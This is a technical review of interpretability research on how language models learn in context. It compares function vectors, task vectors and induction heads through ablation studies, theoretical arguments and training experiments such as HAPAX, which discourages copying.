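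To see what the heads carry, they transplanted the outputs of these six and three weaker ones into a prompt such as "2=2, 3=", where the model would normally answer 3. Together, the outputs made the model favour 4. Each head supplied a different piece of the rule. For example, one promoted the next number up and another suppressed the original number. Activations can therefore carry a rule that contradicts training. But adding one is a familiar operation, so the model may have recognised it and learned from the examples only to apply it after a sum. Ye and colleagues also found that the model did badly at base-8 addition, where the correction to an ordinary sum depends on whether there is a carry. When the sum needed correcting, the model usually left it unchanged.

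In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the heads for this extra step are in layers 29 to 31, while the FV heads that Todd and colleagues reported are all before layer 20. Todd and colleagues averaged their score over many simple tasks, which favours heads that those tasks share. Ye and colleagues regard their heads as a version of the same general mechanism that appears in multi-step tasks. That may be right, but it also means that the original list of FV heads is an incomplete list of the heads that carry tasks.

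### Where the vectors fail

The 2023 papers tested 11 different models between them, and the results turned out to depend heavily on the model. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tried function vectors and Hendel's task vectors on 11 tasks, in a study that covered up to 36 models from 14 families. For each combination of model and task, they compared the vector's best accuracy with the accuracy after five examples. The table gives the percentage of combinations in which the vector reached a given fraction of that accuracy:

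| Method | At least half | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, standard settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% | 16% |

Even with the best settings from a wide search over the layer, the strength of the vector and the number of heads (up to 1,024), the function vector reached less than half the five-shot accuracy in about a quarter of cases. So a success in GPT-J isn't enough to conclude that the method works in language models in general. The researchers may have looked in the wrong place or made the vector too strong, so the failures don't prove that a model has no such vector.

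Da Silva and colleagues' results challenge the idea that a few heads carry the task. When Mistral 7B had to name capitals, the vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. Translation from English also tended to need many heads, although most other tasks worked best with few. If it takes half of a model's heads to reproduce the effect, calling them "function vector heads" doesn't narrow down the explanation much.

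Function vectors also work less well when the answer is more than one word of a sentence. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, a newer small model, on two negation tasks. In "I do not call customer service often", the model had to find either the negating word, "not", or the words it applies to, "call customer service often". With the vectors, accuracy at finding the negating word was about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen. Accuracy at finding the words it applies to was between 0% and 50%, even though the test included only sentences that the models got right with ten examples.

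Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that answers of several words may be hard to trigger with a vector, or that the models don't understand well which words a negation applies to. Answer length can't be the whole explanation, because the vectors had little effect in GPT-J even when the model only had to give the last word the negation applied to. With ten examples in the prompt, the models understood enough to handle these sentences, so the vector left out some of what they had picked up from the examples.

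A theory of why this happens comes from Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. They propose that a task vector acts like a single example, made by blending the real ones. In a simplified transformer with linear attention, the prediction for a query x is proportional to Wx, where each example (xᵢ, yᵢ) contributes to the matrix W:

W = y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ

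With enough varied examples, W can represent complicated mappings. But if the model first blends the examples into one pair, x̄ and ȳ, then W = ȳx̄ᵀ, a rank-one matrix, and every prediction is a multiple of ȳ.

This rules out most tasks that go both ways, such as changing "a" to "A" but "B" to "b". Such a task requires Wx = y and Wy = x for a pair of items x and y. Both results are multiples of ȳ, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W twice then gives c²x = x, so c is either 1 or −1. The only two-way tasks that a single blended example can handle are therefore copying, where y = x, and tasks where y = −x, which Dong and colleagues identify with antonyms.

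They tested the prediction in a Llama model with 7 billion parameters:

| Two-way task | Ten examples | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Upper and lower case | 100% | 55% |
| Present tense and "-ing" form | 80% | 41% |
| Singular and plural | 76% | 51% |
| English and Italian | 70% | 47% |
| Antonyms | 83% | 73% |
| Copying letters | 100% | 98% |

The vectors did well on each direction alone (91% one way and 99% the other for upper and lower case), so the failure comes from combining the two. The theory also predicted the two exceptions, which is impressive, although antonyms fit it only if a model represents opposites as roughly negated vectors.

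There is a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. In a two-way task, the model has to use the query to determine the direction. A vector from a run with a different query may carry the direction for that query, and would then be right about half the time. On either explanation, ten examples give the model something that one fixed vector leaves out.

*Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* identifies one thing that a fixed vector omits. For any attention head, the output with examples in the prompt is

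u = w·u′ + b

where u′ is what the head would output if it could not see the examples, w is the share of its attention that remains on the other tokens, and b is what it reads from the examples. Adding a vector can imitate b, but it doesn't scale down the head's ordinary output by w. This equation holds for every head by the definition of attention, so it isn't evidence for any particular mechanism. The evidence is in what happened when the researchers averaged w and b over prompts and used both in place of the examples. In four models and eight tasks, this did better overall than fixed vectors, which worked on simple mappings but failed when the answer required several steps of reasoning about the input. The locations that mattered also differed from task to task.

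### Vectors that pass the checks but do another task

Researchers usually judge a vector by accuracy. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), for instance, counts a vector as successfully formed if its accuracy is close to few-shot accuracy and higher than accuracy without examples. Some studies also check that different samples of prompts give similar vectors. A vector can meet a loose version of these standards and still encode a different task from the one in the examples.

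This happened in a 2026 experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. The task was to shift a month by a fixed number, so with a shift of three, March becomes June. When the examples used only the months from September to December, the model still learned the shift from its prompt. The vectors were almost identical across separate samples of prompts, and adding them raised accuracy from 8% to 26%. But about 95% of the answers they produced were a month next to the one in the query, whatever the intended shift.

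Accuracy still rose because the average included shifts of 1 and 11, for which a neighbouring month can be the right answer. Vectors from prompts that used all twelve months carried the intended task more often than not. The small number of different months in the examples probably caused the problem, though this was a single model and one family of tasks. An easy precaution is to look at the wrong answers as well as the accuracy, and to ask which other task would produce them.

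Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose a more demanding comparison. Instead of checking only the model's top answer, they compare all the probabilities it assigns to the possible labels:

d = average over queries of KL(P_examples ‖ P_vector)

where P_examples and P_vector are the model's probabilities with the examples and with the vector, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two are identical. On four classification datasets, vectors with a lower d also tended to be more accurate, with most correlations stronger than 0.6. This is a better test of whether a vector reproduces the effect of the examples, because two methods can agree on the top answer and differ on everything else. It would still not show that they reach the same probabilities by the same route.

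### How single examples build the vector

If function vectors are part of how models use examples, it should be possible to follow an example into the vector. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, did this mainly in Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. They restricted the attention of the last token to the query and one example at a time, and summed the outputs of the FV heads to get a vector vᵢ for each example. The vector for the whole prompt was close to a weighted sum of these:

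v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The reconstructed vector and the real one had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 would mean the same direction), and the reconstructed vector triggered the task nearly as well in most cases. Some of this follows from the architecture, because an attention head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it reads. The result is still informative because the researchers could use the same weights for a whole batch of prompts, and could get each example's contribution with the last token unable to see the other examples. This agrees with the blending that Dong and colleagues propose.

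The FV heads paid more attention to unambiguous examples. In a prompt about the past tense, "put" followed by "put" is ambiguous because it also fits copying, while "go" followed by "went" is not. In one test, three of the ten examples were unambiguous. Those three got 32% of the heads' attention to examples when the examples could not exchange information, and 61% when they could. So the earlier layers compare examples with one another, and the FV heads then read mostly from the ones that identify the task.

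Wang and colleagues also swapped parts of the attention computation between the two conditions. Letting the examples exchange information improved the vector mostly by changing where the heads attended, and less consistently by changing what information they took from there. When they corrupted parts of the prompt, which examples the heads attended to usually depended more on the other examples than on the query. This is a problem for accounts in which the model looks up the example most similar to the query, at least for these heads. For capitalisation, however, the query mattered more.

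This detailed account of how a model builds a task vector makes the vectors look less like an artefact of the extraction method. But the tasks were again simple mappings, and the researchers chose the heads by their FV scores, so they would miss anything different that other heads do with the examples.

### Are function vectors credited with too much?

Todd and colleagues wrote that function vectors are "not yet a complete accounting of how ICL works". Hendel and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion, that "ICL functions by compressing a given training set into a single task vector", although they acknowledged in their limitations section that they studied simple tasks with one-token answers and that harder tasks may need more than one vector. Wang and colleagues call the function vector "a causal mechanism underlying ICL" in their introduction, but later limit their conclusions to how the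 vector forms and leave open what the rest of the model does with it. Without these qualifications, the general statements in the latter two papers claim more than the experiments support.

The term "function vector" has also become looser. Yanaka and Yamamoto use it for both Todd's vectors and Hendel's, and Ye and colleagues extend the idea to a separate set of heads. If any activation that carries information about the task counts as a function vector, then in-context learning must work through them. Information from the examples can reach the last token only through attention heads, so some activations must carry whatever the model learned from the examples. Finding these activations is useful, but there was little doubt that they existed.

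Three more specific claims are falsifiable. The first is that a few heads carry most of the task information, which holds for many simple tasks but not for capitals in Mistral 7B. The second is that the same vector works for every query, which fails for most two-way tasks. The third is that the vector captures most of what the examples contribute, which is true of one-word relations in some models, such as the largest Llama 2, but false of finding what a negation applies to. Function vectors deserve substantial credit for one-word relations, but crediting them with in-context learning as a whole overstates their role.

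Even for one-word relations, transplanting activations into a prompt without examples gives the model one way to reach the answer but leaves any others intact. To find out whether a model relies on its FV heads when it has examples, and whether it relies on them more than on induction heads, researchers have to ablate the heads.

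## Removing attention heads from trained models

A 2024 ablation study found that few-shot accuracy depended heavily on induction heads. A 2025 ablation study found that few-shot accuracy depended mainly on function vector (FV) heads, and that induction heads hardly mattered in models above a billion parameters. The results are compatible because the studies used different tasks and the two types of head are hard to separate.

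### An ablation study that favoured induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested two open models, Llama-3-8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304 heads). They scored every head on repeated random tokens, then replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring 1% or 3% with those heads' average outputs on ordinary English sentences. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

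Their first tasks used invented labels. In one, four letters get the label "Foo" if two letters alternate, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if the letters are random. In another, a fruit followed by an animal ("grape shark") is "Foo", while a piece of furniture followed by a profession ("couch soldier") is "Bar". Without examples, both models scored about 50%, which is guessing. With ten examples, they scored as follows:

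| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, alternating letters | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama, word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| InternLM, alternating letters | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| InternLM, word pairs | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

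The induction heads clearly matter more than random heads, but their share of the benefit from the examples varies widely by model and task. Removing the top 3% eliminates 96% of that benefit for Llama on letters, 61% for Llama on word pairs, and only 14% for InternLM on word pairs. Removing a random 3% of Llama's heads also eliminates 28% of the benefit on letters. It is implausible that about 31 random heads hold more than a quarter of the capability, so some of the damage from any ablation is general disruption to the model.

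Crosbie and Shutova also tested seven ordinary classification datasets and measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. They left out datasets on which the examples didn't help. When Llama judged whether sentences were subjective, removing the top 1% of induction heads cut the improvement by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On film-review sentiment, it cut the improvement by 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without them. On hate speech detection, however, removing induction heads didn't hurt Llama more than removing random ones.

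A head that scores well on random tokens might still contribute to these tasks in some other way. To test this, the researchers left the heads in place and stopped each token from attending to tokens that had followed a similar token. At "grape", a head could no longer attend to words that had followed earlier fruits, and at the final colon it could no longer attend to the earlier labels. On alternating letters, blocking this attention in the top 3% of heads reduced Llama's accuracy to 58.7%, nearly as low as removing the heads did. In InternLM, blocking reduced accuracy more than removal did (61.2% compared with 72.5%).

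Crosbie and Shutova take this as evidence that the heads perform fuzzy induction. It is good evidence that the heads matter because of what they read at those positions. But an FV head also needs information about the labels, so blocking its attention to them could disable it too. The experiment doesn't distinguish a head that copies a matching label from one that reads the labels to identify the task.

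The paper's title calls induction heads "an essential mechanism", and the results support this for some of the tasks. According to the limitations section, other mechanisms may also contribute, and disabling one part of a model can't, even in principle, show that it is the only part involved.

### Separating two overlapping groups of heads

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and FV heads directly in 12 models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four sizes of GPT-2, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They gave every head an induction score (its prefix-matching score) and an FV score, then treated the top 2% on each score as the induction heads and the FV heads. The top 2% is about 20 heads in the largest models and one in the smallest, which has 48 heads in total.

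They found FV heads with 26 tasks and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 others, to avoid testing heads on the tasks used to select them. Each of the 19 tasks had 100 prompts, with ten examples per prompt. They removed a head by replacing its output with its average output over their tasks.

In seven models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was between 5% and 15%. But in most models, a typical FV head was at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and a typical induction head was about as high for FV score. In a model with 1,024 heads, a head at the 95th percentile ranks roughly 51st. An experiment that removes the 5% or 10% of heads with the highest induction scores will therefore also remove a good number of FV heads.

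Yin and Steinhardt first ignored this problem and removed the top 1% to 20% of heads by each score. Removing FV heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models, but removing induction heads still reduced it more than removing random heads. As they removed more heads, the two accuracy curves converged, which one would expect if the two sets of heads increasingly overlapped.

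They then repeated the experiment "with exclusion". To remove n induction heads, they chose the n heads with the highest induction scores, skipping any in the top 2% by FV score. When removing FV heads, they likewise skipped the top 2% by induction score. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing FV heads still greatly reduced accuracy. Much of the harm in the first experiment had therefore come from removing heads that scored high on both measures. The results were similar when the researchers replaced a head's output with zeros or with another head's output. The final version of the paper concludes that few-shot learning is "driven primarily by FV heads, especially in larger models".

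This is strong evidence against crediting few-shot accuracy to heads just because they pass the test on random tokens, but weaker evidence that induction, as an operation, is unimportant. Removing a head that does both jobs stops both, and leaving it in place doesn't reveal which one the model was using. The experiment shows only that induction heads without a top FV score are dispensable.

The scoring also gives FV heads an advantage in the ablation. The induction score measures where a head attends on random tokens, while the FV score measures whether a head's output makes correct answers more likely after worked examples, which is close to what the ablation measures. Separate tasks prevent direct leakage but don't remove this advantage. A head that performs fuzzy induction on meaningful text but does nothing on random tokens could get a low induction score and a high FV score, and its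 contribution would then count in favour of function vectors.

This possibility has some support. Researchers have defined *symbolic* induction heads, which continue an abstract pattern instead of a repeated token. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.82 between being a symbolic induction head and being a head that produces function vectors. It also tests the connection in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, using patterns in which the third item repeats the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). With no examples, a function vector raised accuracy from 1% to 86% on ABA and from 11% to 89% on ABB. The researchers then removed seven symbolic induction heads. Accuracy fell to 65% on ABA but stayed at 89% on ABB, so the vector replaced what those heads supply partly for ABA and fully for ABB. When they instead removed nine heads that retrieve the answer,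 accuracy fell to 13% on ABA and 29% on ABB.

Induction heads and FV heads are mostly different heads under the random-token definition. Under a more abstract definition, they are largely the same heads, so it makes less sense to ask which of them drives in-context learning.

It is also unclear how much of Crosbie and Shutova's result the overlap explains. They removed at most 3% of heads, and Yin and Steinhardt did not repeat the test on the same models. The tasks also differed. To match a letter pattern to "Foo" or "Bar", a model has to pick up an invented pairing and copy a label from the prompt. Most of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks came from Todd and colleagues' collection, where many tasks use a relation that the model already learned in training. Induction heads may really be more important for tasks with invented pairings.

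### Opposite rankings on the two measures

Yin and Steinhardt also measured the token-loss difference on 10,000 texts, and the ranking reversed. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing FV heads did. They attribute their departure from earlier work mainly to the choice of measure, more than to the overlap between heads or the small size of the models studied before.

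One reason for the reversal is that the token-loss difference doesn't change when removing heads does equal damage at token 50 and token 500. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intact model's losses at those tokens are 2.6 and 2.2, a difference of 0.4. If removing some heads adds 0.3 to both losses, the difference is still 0.4, although the model predicts worse at both positions. If removing other heads adds 0.1 at token 50 and 0.3 at token 500, the difference falls to 0.2, although the total increase in loss is smaller.

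Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found roughly this pattern. They applied the exclusion method to three models of about 3 billion parameters and got the same opposite rankings. When they measured the damage token by token, removing FV heads raised the loss early in a text and the damage then levelled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing with position. In the ordinary model of the three, FV heads remained more important than induction heads even late in the text. The larger effect of induction heads on the token-loss difference therefore means that their contribution grows more between the two positions, not that they contribute more to predicting later tokens.

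Both studies compare heads separately within each measure, so they don't have to convert between ten points of accuracy and 0.1 nats of loss, which have no common unit. *Reading Without a Reader* had to abandon a comparison of how much the same ablations harmed two abilities, partly because the result depended on how the damage was scaled.

The gap in few-shot accuracy between removing the two types of head was small in the smallest Pythia model and widened as models grew, while the opposite gap in the token-loss difference shrank. Olsson and colleagues ablated heads in small models and measured the token-loss difference, both of which make induction heads look relatively important. The cause of the trend is unclear. FV scores didn't rise steadily with size, and Llama 2, one of the two largest models, had unusually low ones.

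A head's importance can depend on how a model is built as well as on its size. Kapl and colleagues trained three models on the same text. They trained one in the ordinary way, built another by repeatedly copying layers of a smaller model during training, and had the third run some of its layers twice. Removing larger numbers of induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more in the copied and looped models than in the ordinary one, though FV heads still mattered more in all three. In the copied model, the 12 strongest induction heads descended from four heads in the original four-layer network. A percentage from one model is therefore weak evidence about in-context learning in general.

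### FV heads that begin as induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through eight copies of each Pythia model saved during training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000. FV heads appeared at around step 16,000 and continued to strengthen until the end of training. Many FV heads had first behaved like induction heads, with induction scores as high as those of heads that remained induction heads. Their induction scores then fell while their FV scores rose, and Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change in the opposite direction.

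Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, long before FV heads were prominent, and then kept improving. FV heads as measured can't easily explain that early rise. Induction heads might be responsible, but the only evidence for this is again the timing.

Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures. The first is that induction is a simple early mechanism that helps the model learn the more effective FV mechanism, which then replaces it. This fits the one-way change, but some FV heads never had high induction scores. The second is that FV heads combine induction with something else, and their induction scores fall only because they split their attention among more functions. But removing FV heads with little induction behaviour still greatly reduces accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt favour the first conjecture but call it speculation. They suggest suppressing induction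 heads during training to see whether FV heads still develop. Şahin and colleagues later did something similar when they discouraged copying.

### Why ablation effects don't add up to shares

Model components often don't contribute independently to a capability, so ablation results often can't be read as shares of it, such as 60% from one group of heads and 30% from another.

When attention heads work in series, adding up their separate effects counts the same loss more than once. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that identify which context a token belongs to, so that later induction heads can find the right earlier case. Removing one of these heads greatly reduced a later induction head's ability to attend to the right place. If each head's share of in-context learning is measured by removing that head alone, the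 shares can therefore add up to more than 100%.

Removing a head can also understate its contribution if other heads are redundant with it or if the model compensates for the damage as it runs. In *Redundant Attention Heads in Large Language Models For In Context Learning*, a researcher copied the residual stream from a run with context into a run without it, to find the first layer at which the copy carried the task. In the intact model, this was layer 12. Removing every attention head in layers 10 and 11 barely changed the model's answer, but the task now first appeared just before layer 14, and backup heads in layer 13 had become strongly active. Removing layer 13 as well moved that point to layer 16. Layers 10 and 11 may therefore have contributed in the intact model, although removing their heads did almost no harm.

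A group of heads can also have a small total effect because its members work against each other. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied three Pythia models on prompts such as this:

```
3,5,A  1,2,B  4,5,A  2,3,B  6,3,
```

Here the label is A if the numbers add up to more than 7, so the answer is A. Wang looked for heads whose contribution to the answer depended on the labels in the examples. To determine which way each head pushed, Wang used pairs of prompts with the same final numbers but different rules. "Writers" support the right label and "cancellers" suppress it. Wang then fixed the two groups and removed them on 500 new prompts, using this score:

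R = log p(right label) − log p(wrong label)

The clearest case was the 410-million-parameter model on a set of threshold and equality rules, where Wang found eight writers and six cancellers:

| | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score, outputs set to zero | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 |
| Change in score, outputs set to average | −0.34 | +0.29 | −0.17 |
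| Accuracy, outputs set to zero (54.6% intact) | 49.4% | 61.4% | 57.6% |

Setting the writers' outputs to zero cuts the odds of the right label by about a fifth, and doing the same to the cancellers raises them by about a third. The two changes add up to +0.04, and the measured effect of removing both groups is indistinguishable from zero. Someone who removed all 14 heads together and looked only at the average score would conclude that they were irrelevant, although each group matters.

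Percentages make even less sense here. If we take 50% as the accuracy without useful examples, the examples add only 4.6 points. Removing the writers lowers accuracy by 5.2 points, or 113% of that benefit. Removing the cancellers raises it by 6.8 points, so their share is −148%. The model was barely above guessing, which exaggerates these figures, but they follow correctly from the formula.

Removing both groups of heads raised accuracy by three points but left the average score unchanged. The two measures can move differently because the average score reflects every change in probability, while accuracy changes only when answers switch between right and wrong.

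Wang's result suggests another reason to be cautious about concluding that induction heads are unimportant. Yin and Steinhardt selected FV heads for their positive effect on correct answers, but selected induction heads only by where they attend. Some of those induction heads could help and others hinder, so removing them together could have little total effect. Yin and Steinhardt's group ablations don't test whether the effects cancel in this way.

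Cancellers can help as a group on other tasks. When Wang removed the same six on antonym prompts, support for the right answer fell sharply. Wang also selected heads by a different procedure from Todd and colleagues, and notes that it is not yet known how much the two selections overlap. The title of Wang's paper is therefore broader than its evidence, which concerns *candidate* FV heads on two families of artificial rules.

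### Zero or average

The joint effect of about zero in the table above depends on how Wang removed the heads. When Wang replaced their outputs with averages, the score fell by 0.17, and the confidence interval excluded zero. The method mattered more in the 1-billion-parameter model on rules about divisibility, where setting the writers' outputs to zero reduced accuracy from 54.6% to 31.2%, while setting them to their averages raised it to 63.4%.

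During training, later layers adapt to a head's usual output, including any part that is the same on every prompt. Setting the output to zero removes that constant part too and can put the model in a state that never occurred in training. Setting it to its average across prompts keeps the constant part and removes only what varies, so it is usually the better way to test whether a model uses information specific to a prompt.

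But it matters which prompts go into the average. An FV head's average output over antonym prompts is part of the antonym function vector, so replacing the head's output with that average would preserve the information the experiment is meant to remove. Yin and Steinhardt averaged over many tasks, which obscures the identity of the task but may preserve a general signal that a list of examples is in progress. Crosbie and Shutova averaged over ordinary sentences, which removes that signal too. None of these choices is wrong, but each study removes slightly different information, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

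### A case where induction explains more than expected

So far, more careful ablations have mostly reduced the credit due to induction heads, but in one recent dispute they increased it. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, gave Llama-3.1-8B long lists of words that traced random walks on a hidden graph. In the grid version, 16 unrelated words such as "apple" and "bird" occupy a four-by-four grid, and each word in the list is a neighbour of the one before. After about 1,000 words, the model put about 90% of its probability on valid neighbours. Its internal representations of the words had also changed, and they formed a grid when plotted in two dimensions. The researchers proposed that the model reorganises its representations to reflect the graph and that this lets it perform the task.

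*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. In a random walk on the grid, every word that has followed "apple" is a neighbour of "apple", so an induction head can give a valid answer by copying any of these words, without the model needing a map of the grid.

Arditi tested this by setting heads to zero:

| Heads removed | Probability on valid neighbours |
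|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

Guessing among the 16 words would score about 0.19. Measured by removal, the top 32 induction heads therefore account for about 70% of the benefit of the context, and the top 32 previous-token heads for about 85%. These shares can add up to more than 100% because induction heads depend on previous-token heads.

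The grid-shaped representations may have an equally simple origin. In a random walk the previous word is always a neighbour, so previous-token heads mix information about a neighbour into each word. Arditi imitated this by giving each of the 16 words a random vector eᵢ and adding the average of its neighbours' vectors:

new eᵢ = eᵢ + average of eⱼ over the neighbours j of i

One round of this turned a shapeless cloud of points into a clear grid. In the real model, removing previous-token heads disrupted the grid, as this explanation predicts. Removing the top induction heads left the grid in place but made the model much worse at the task, so the grid alone is not enough for good performance.

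This is a good example of a familiar mechanism deserving more credit than a more sophisticated-looking explanation. But the ablations don't fully support the abstract's claim that induction circuits can "fully" explain performance. With 32 induction heads removed, the model still scored twice as well as guessing and kept improving as the list grew. Weaker induction heads among the remaining 992 might be responsible, or something else might. Arditi also acknowledges that previous-token heads are active from the first words, while the grid becomes visible only much later, which the simple model doesn't explain. Copying can solve this task by design, so the result doesn't extend to tasks that copying can't solve.

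Ransome's *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (2026) replicated the grid and then deleted the three dimensions of the residual stream that contained most of it. Probability on valid neighbours fell from 89% to 70%, while deleting three random dimensions had no effect. Removing 32 of what Ransome calls copy heads (apparently Arditi's previous-token heads) alone reduced it to 28%, and doing both reduced it to 20%. Deleting the grid dimensions therefore lowered the probability by about 20 points in the intact model but only 8 once the heads were gone, so the two effects overlap substantially. Ransome concludes that the grid is part of how these heads help. That is possible, but those dimensions also contain information about each word's identity and what came before it, and losing this would impair an ordinary induction circuit even if the model never used the grid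 as a map.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that copying and a representation of the graph operate together. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring and recovered both shapes from separate dimensions of the model's activations. They then copied the residual stream at the last word from a run on one graph into a run on the other. In late layers, this almost completely transferred the preference for the first graph's neighbours, even for pairs of neighbours that had never appeared in the second run's prompt. They take this as evidence that the model was not merely replaying what it had seen.

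However, the pairs could still have appeared in the prompt of the first run, which supplied the transplanted activation. An induction head in that run could have copied the neighbours into the residual stream, and the transplant would carry them over. In late layers, the residual stream at the last word already contains much of the answer, whatever mechanism produced it. Kowalyshyn and colleagues did not remove individual heads, but they list this as a next step. A better test would remove induction heads and check whether the model can still predict neighbours that never occurred side by side in its prompt, since copying can't supply those.

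## Training models with copying discouraged or encouraged

Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction heads help a model learn the function vector (FV) mechanism. Ablating a finished model can't test this, because removing induction heads at the end of training might do little harm even if the model needed them to become a good in-context learner.

To test whether a later ability depends on the heads, researchers have to keep the heads from forming and see whether the ability still develops. Şahin and colleagues mention earlier work that found such a dependency in models that fill in missing words, which could acquire grammatical abilities only after an attention pattern that follows syntax had appeared. For in-context learning, Şahin and colleagues discouraged copying during training, while Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, gave models extra practice at it.

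### Training against copying

A language model normally incurs a loss on every token of its training text. Şahin and colleagues' method leaves out every token that completes a pair already seen in the passage, because an induction head could have predicted it. They call the method HAPAX, after *hapax legomena*, the linguists' term for words that occur only once in a text. The positions left out are

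M = {j : (xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) = (xⱼ₋₁, xⱼ) for some i < j}

and the loss is the average of −log p(xⱼ) over all other positions.

For example, a text might mention "Mr Dursley" and later "Mrs Dursley", with the surname split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". The second "D" still counts towards the loss because it follows "Mrs" instead of "Mr". The second "urs" and "ley" don't count, because the pairs "D urs" and "urs ley" have occurred before, but the model still reads these tokens as input.

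Under this rule, a position doesn't count if the current token occurred earlier in the passage and the same token follows it again. An induction head that copied the earlier continuation would therefore be wrong at every position that does count. So HAPAX both removes the reward for copying and trains the model to avoid it, which affects how the results should be read.

Şahin and colleagues trained an ordinary model and a HAPAX model, each with a billion parameters, on the same 41.7 billion tokens. HAPAX left 31.7% of these tokens out of the loss. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point, mostly in a sudden early spike. Only one head did so in the HAPAX model, and its score rose gradually. Many of the HAPAX model's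 high-scoring heads did not work as induction heads. Six of its top ten made the right token less likely, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model.

To test whether training on fewer tokens had caused the loss of copying, the researchers trained a third model with the same number of tokens per passage left out at random. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model repeated random tokens with 93.7% accuracy, the random-masking model with 93.5% and the HAPAX model with 13.3%. The loss therefore came from which tokens were left out. The random-masking model was trained for only 5,000 of the 19,900 steps, so its few-shot accuracy can't be compared with that of the finished models.

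HAPAX reduced copying without eliminating it. At 5,000 steps, the HAPAX model had about a seventh of the ordinary model's accuracy on random tokens. By the end of training it had about a third, so it seems to have regained some of the ability, possibly because previous-token heads have other uses, such as joining the pieces of a split word, and later heads can use the information they provide. When the researchers inserted the output of a layer with previous-token heads into an untrained model, the highest prefix-matching score in later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. This score is still weak, but some heads evidently tend towards prefix matching before any training.

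More direct ways to prevent induction heads had failed. The researchers first added the prefix-matching score to the loss as a penalty. Scores measured on the training text fell, but models still learned to repeat random tokens by reading the information from a neighbouring position. The researchers also tried resetting any head that scored above 0.3, but a 160-million-parameter model ended up with three times as many induction heads as usual. A model with low prefix-matching scores may therefore still be able to copy, which is a reason to test its behaviour as well as its heads.

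### Few-shot accuracy after HAPAX

Şahin and colleagues tested the models on 34 abstractive tasks with five examples each. They ran each task in the standard way, and again without any examples that had the same answer as the query, so that a model couldn't find the right answer among the labels in the prompt.

| Tasks | Ordinary, standard | HAPAX, standard | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
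|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and spelling (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Facts (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Whole sentences or passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All 34, 1 billion parameters | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| All 34, 2.8 billion parameters | 23.0% | 25.2% | 18.4% | 30.3% |

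Discouraging copying hardly changed average accuracy on the standard test, and the HAPAX models did better when the answer was excluded. Both one-billion-parameter models were more accurate on most tasks with five examples in the prompt than with one, so they were using the examples.

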